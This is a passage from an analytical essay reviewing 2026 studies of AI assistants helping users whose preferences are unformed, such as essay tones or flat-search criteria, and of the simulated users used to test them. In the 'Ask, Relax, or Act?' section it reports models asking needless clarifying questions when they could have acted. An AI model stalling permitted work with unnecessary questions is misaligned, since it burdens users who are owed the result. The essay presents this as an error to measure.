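In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models for users whose goals are unformed. The paper describes someone who asks for a personal essay, finds the first draft too neutral, and can't say what tone they would prefer. The next draft is too emotional, and the third is too distant. The person realises only after seeing all three that they want an essay that is revealing but restrained.

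The simulated user has a tree of wishes that runs from general to specific. In a search for a flat, "a pleasant street" might lead to "quiet at night", and that to "a bedroom facing the courtyard". The user starts with a few general wishes and can discover a more specific one only after discovering the wish above it. They can mention only the wishes they have discovered.

A user discovers a wish when the assistant asks about it specifically or shows something that satisfies it. "What kind of street would you like?" is too general, but "Does it need to be quiet at night?" works, as does a listing for a silent courtyard. Enough near misses also lead to full discovery, after an intermediate stage in which the user can only hint at the wish.

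Kim and colleagues built the trees by having a language model list the requirements that an existing story, article or drawing met, and then make those requirements more and more general. In conversations with simulated users, the assistant earns one point for each newly discovered wish and loses up to one point if its reply is too long. The researchers used the resulting conversations to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The table shows how many wishes the simulated users discovered in five turns with Qwen.

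| Task | Original model | Told to help users discover what they want | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 35.2% | 39.0% | 45.2% |
| Technical writing | 40.7% | 41.3% | 48.2% |
| Drawing | 47.0% | 47.0% | 48.7% |

These percentages cover only the wishes that users discovered with some models but not others. The finished work improved less. In creative writing, the share of specific wishes it satisfied rose from 30.4% to 33.7%. With Llama, training brought no gain in technical writing.

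Clarifying questions sometimes lowered scores. When the researchers told the original Llama to help users discover their wishes, its score on drawings fell from 45.6% to 40.0%, because it mostly asked questions that the users couldn't answer. A model that another team had trained to ask follow-up questions scored 43.0%. This result is partly due to the simulator's rules, under which an open question can never reveal an undiscovered wish, whereas a real person might work out an answer while trying to give one.

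In creative writing, the best version of Qwen switched between revising a single draft and offering alternatives. The original model almost always revised a single draft, and after the first stage of training it offered alternatives too often. Settling on a draft can help a user discover a more specific wish, just as a person has to choose a quiet street before they can notice which side of the building the bedroom is on.

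Kim and colleagues then had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. With the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the version with added instructions. If the groups were equal in size, as the percentages suggest, those figures represent 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25. These differences are far too small to show that training improved the ratings. People who used the trained model were satisfied earlier in the conversation, and the time they took varied less. One said that the model "anticipated what I was thinking", while others found its options overwhelming or said that it had thrown out an idea they only wanted to adjust.

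The study doesn't show how many participants had an unformed goal. They chose a topic from a list, and the researchers assumed that most would start without a clear idea. The study also doesn't show whether the model helped people find a preference or gave them one. The simulated user can only discover wishes that are already in the tree, but a real user with no leaning might adopt whatever the assistant suggests. That would raise the same question about influence as Bob's conversion.

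### Preferences that appear or give way during a search

*ACCORD* (2026) tests both kinds of goal together. Its agents shop in a simulated store with over a million products, or book flights, hotels, cars and restaurants for a trip. Each domain has 100 scenarios, which together cover four kinds of preference. The scores below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models tested. A score of 1 means the agent met every preference of that kind.

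| Kind of preference | What it would be in a flat search | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated | The user needs a lift and says so if asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | The user wants a balcony but could manage without one | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | The user wants to pay 700 euros and accepts 800 on learning that nothing is cheaper | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | The user sees a courtyard bedroom and realises that they want one | 0.23 | 0.65 |

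Only triggered preferences are unformed in the sense used here. The simulated user deflects general questions and reveals a triggered preference only when the agent mentions the exact feature. The score for flexible preferences is high partly because the agent gets some credit even when it doesn't meet them.

*ACCORD* reports that triggered preferences are the hardest for every model in both domains, but its scores support this only in shopping, where no model scored above 0.30. In travel, several models scored slightly lower on unachievable preferences. Travel is probably easier because each search covers only about 14 options, one of which meets every preference. An agent that finds this option through the user's other preferences also satisfies the triggered one, even if the agent never brought it up.

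An AI assistant can meet most of its users' preferences and still give few users everything they wanted. Claude achieved a perfect result in 26% of shopping scenarios and 21% of trips. A language model judged the purchases, and fixed rules scored the trips.

The researchers also tried a rule that made the agent declare before each step whether it was unsure about a relevant preference. If it was, it had to write to the user; otherwise, it had to act. Weaker models asked so many questions that they ran out of turns. Llama-3.1-70B completed 96% of the trips without the rule and 23% with it, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 100% to 57%.

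The rule barely changed the stronger models' scores. *ACCORD* attributes this to the rule not changing their behaviour, but it did change Claude's. On trips, Claude's average number of messages rose from 4.5 to 7.5, while its overall score rose only from 0.810 to 0.816 and its score for triggered preferences from 0.651 to 0.657. An agent that asks only when it notices a gap in what it knows has no reason to mention courtyard bedrooms to someone who has never thought of them. To find out whether they would like one, it would have to show them options they hadn't asked for, as when an agent books a learner into rooms they haven't tried.

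### Noticing when the answer doesn't matter

An agent doesn't have to settle every uncertainty. In the earlier shortlist, flat A was better than flat D whether ten minutes of commuting were worth 50 euros or 200. If those were the only flats available, the agent could choose A without knowing the principal's exchange rate between time and money, or even whether they had one.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a test for what an agent should do when it lacks information about what the user wants. If one option is acceptable whatever the missing information turns out to be, the agent should act. If every possibility has an acceptable option but no single option suits them all, it should ask. If no option meets the requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them, because learning more about the user's preferences won't make any option suitable.

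In one of their examples, four flatmates rank four flats, and the rule is to pick the flat whose lowest ranking is the best. Flat 1 wins because nobody ranks it below third, while every other flat is somebody's last choice. In one task, the agent knows that flats 1 and 3 are one flatmate's second and third choices, but not in which order. Flat 1 wins either way, so the agent should act without asking. In the matching task, flats 1 and 2 are the same person's third and fourth choices, again in an unknown order. If flat 1 comes last, flat 2 wins instead, so the agent has to ask.

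Li and colleagues compared models on 4,320 tasks, and the agent should act in half of them. Their comparison includes much newer models than the other tests do.

| Model | Asked or proposed a change when it should have acted | Responded wrongly when it should have asked or proposed a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.7% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 5.7% |

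Needless questions were therefore the more common error for all three models. One reason is that they couldn't always work out that the possibilities led to the same choice. Gemini made the right decision in 98% of the apartment tasks but only 81% of a harder kind of task, which involved pairing members of two groups.

In a second comparison, on 2,160 tasks of the same kind, Li and colleagues gave the models clearer instructions, which specified exactly what each response had to contain and asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possibility. The share of correct decisions rose from 92.6% to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra and from 85.7% to 94.2% for Claude. With these instructions in place, reminding the models that they could ask or propose a change made little further difference.

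Some models also acted too soon. In a follow-up with 540 tasks that did require a question or a change, the model had to wait for a reply before choosing. GPT-6 Astra completed 99% of them. Most of Claude's failures came before it received a reply, often because it had already named an action.

Sikes and Sreedharan, by contrast, found that models asked nothing. They had told the models to name the goals, whereas Li and colleagues listed asking among the permitted responses. How often a model asks may depend as much on the prompt as on how well the model judges what it needs to know.

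The tasks spell out every possibility, and the missing preference always exists, so they don't test how models treat someone who is undecided. Avoiding needless questions matters more with such a person, though. Someone who knows their ranking can answer a needless question in seconds, but an undecided person may have to think hard about a choice that makes no difference, or invent an answer that they then feel bound to repeat.

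### Describing a preference or showing it

People can also have trouble putting a preference into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared written instructions with examples of people's choices. In the experiment, 267 participants made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and their pay could depend on how well the agent chose. Later, they made 13 similar choices themselves.

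Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of these later choices when given the earlier ones, and 71% when given the written instructions. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only 0.4 choices per person. Two earlier choices were enough for the model to predict as accurately as it did from the instructions. The results were similar with GPT-5.4.

Much of the gap comes from how participants worded their instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, an agent that followed them predicted choices about as well as one that saw the choices themselves. Useful instructions were therefore possible, but people found them hard to write.

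Choices worked better for about half of the participants and instructions for a quarter, while the method made no difference for the rest. The advantage of choices was largest among people who often violated expected utility theory, for example by preferring a sure payment to a gamble but switching to the gamble when the chance of winning each was cut by the same proportion. When participants had to pick one of the two agents, they didn't pick the one that worked better for them significantly more often than chance.

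It isn't clear how much of the remaining 26% an agent could predict. The later lotteries were slightly different from the earlier ones, so a prediction could have missed because the model of the person was poor or because the person was nearly undecided. In a flat search, an agent could start by offering a few choices between real listings, then describe the pattern it sees and ask the person whether it's right. That would help someone who can't describe their taste, but if they haven't formed one, their first choices will also be guesses.

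### Do the simulated users behave like undecided people?

Most of the scores in this section depend on how well a language model simulates a person. The table compares the simulated users in the four studies that describe them in detail.

| Study | What the simulated user starts with | Whether its wishes can change |
|---|---|---|
| Tsaknakis and colleagues | One to three fixed preferences | No |
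| Sikes and Sreedharan | The complete list of goals | No |
| Kim and colleagues | A few general wishes and a hidden tree of specific ones | It can add wishes but never drops one |
| *ACCORD* | All its preferences, with rules for when to reveal each | It accepts a fallback if its first wish is impossible |

Even in the last two studies, the unformed preference exists from the start, and the simulator withholds it until the assistant says the right thing. A real person looking at a courtyard bedroom might like it, dislike it, or like it until they notice how dark it is, but the simulated user has one correct response. Its hesitation also ends according to a rule, which a model can learn through training. Kim and colleagues found that their trained model stayed ahead when they changed the language model behind the simulator and some of its settings, but all those versions used the same kind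 of tree.

Simulated users sometimes contradict themselves by accident. *ACCORD* tested its simulator, GPT-5.1, on conversations from the benchmark. In travel, the simulator failed to object in 22% of cases where the agent described an option that conflicted with something the user had already said. When the agent mentioned the exact feature that should have triggered a new preference, the simulator failed to state that preference in 22% of cases in shopping and 25% in travel. The low scores for triggered preferences are therefore partly due to simulator errors, since some agents mentioned the right feature and got no response.

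*ACCORD* treats inconsistency in its simulated users as a defect. A second model checks each reply against the user's instructions and the conversation so far, and has the simulator try again if a reply doesn't match. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also removes inconsistency that real people show. In the kidney studies, participants departed from their usual answer up to one time in five.

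A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an assistant satisfies all three preferences of a consistent user 90% of the time. If each answer from a less consistent user has a 20% chance of misreporting what that user usually wants, and the assistant believes every answer, all three will be right only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The assistant's success rate would fall to about 46%. This estimate is pessimistic because people rarely waver about preferences such as avoiding spicy food, though they are more likely to waver about how much a shorter commute is worth.

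Other features of the simulated users make the assistant's job harder than it would be with people. The simulated users volunteer almost nothing, while a real person might object to a bad draft without being asked. When Tsaknakis and colleagues let them do this, success rose sharply. People also may not change their minds often during a short task. Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal in only four of their 75 real conversations. But those sessions took about 15 minutes, while a flat search can last for weeks, and viewings along the way may change what the person wants.
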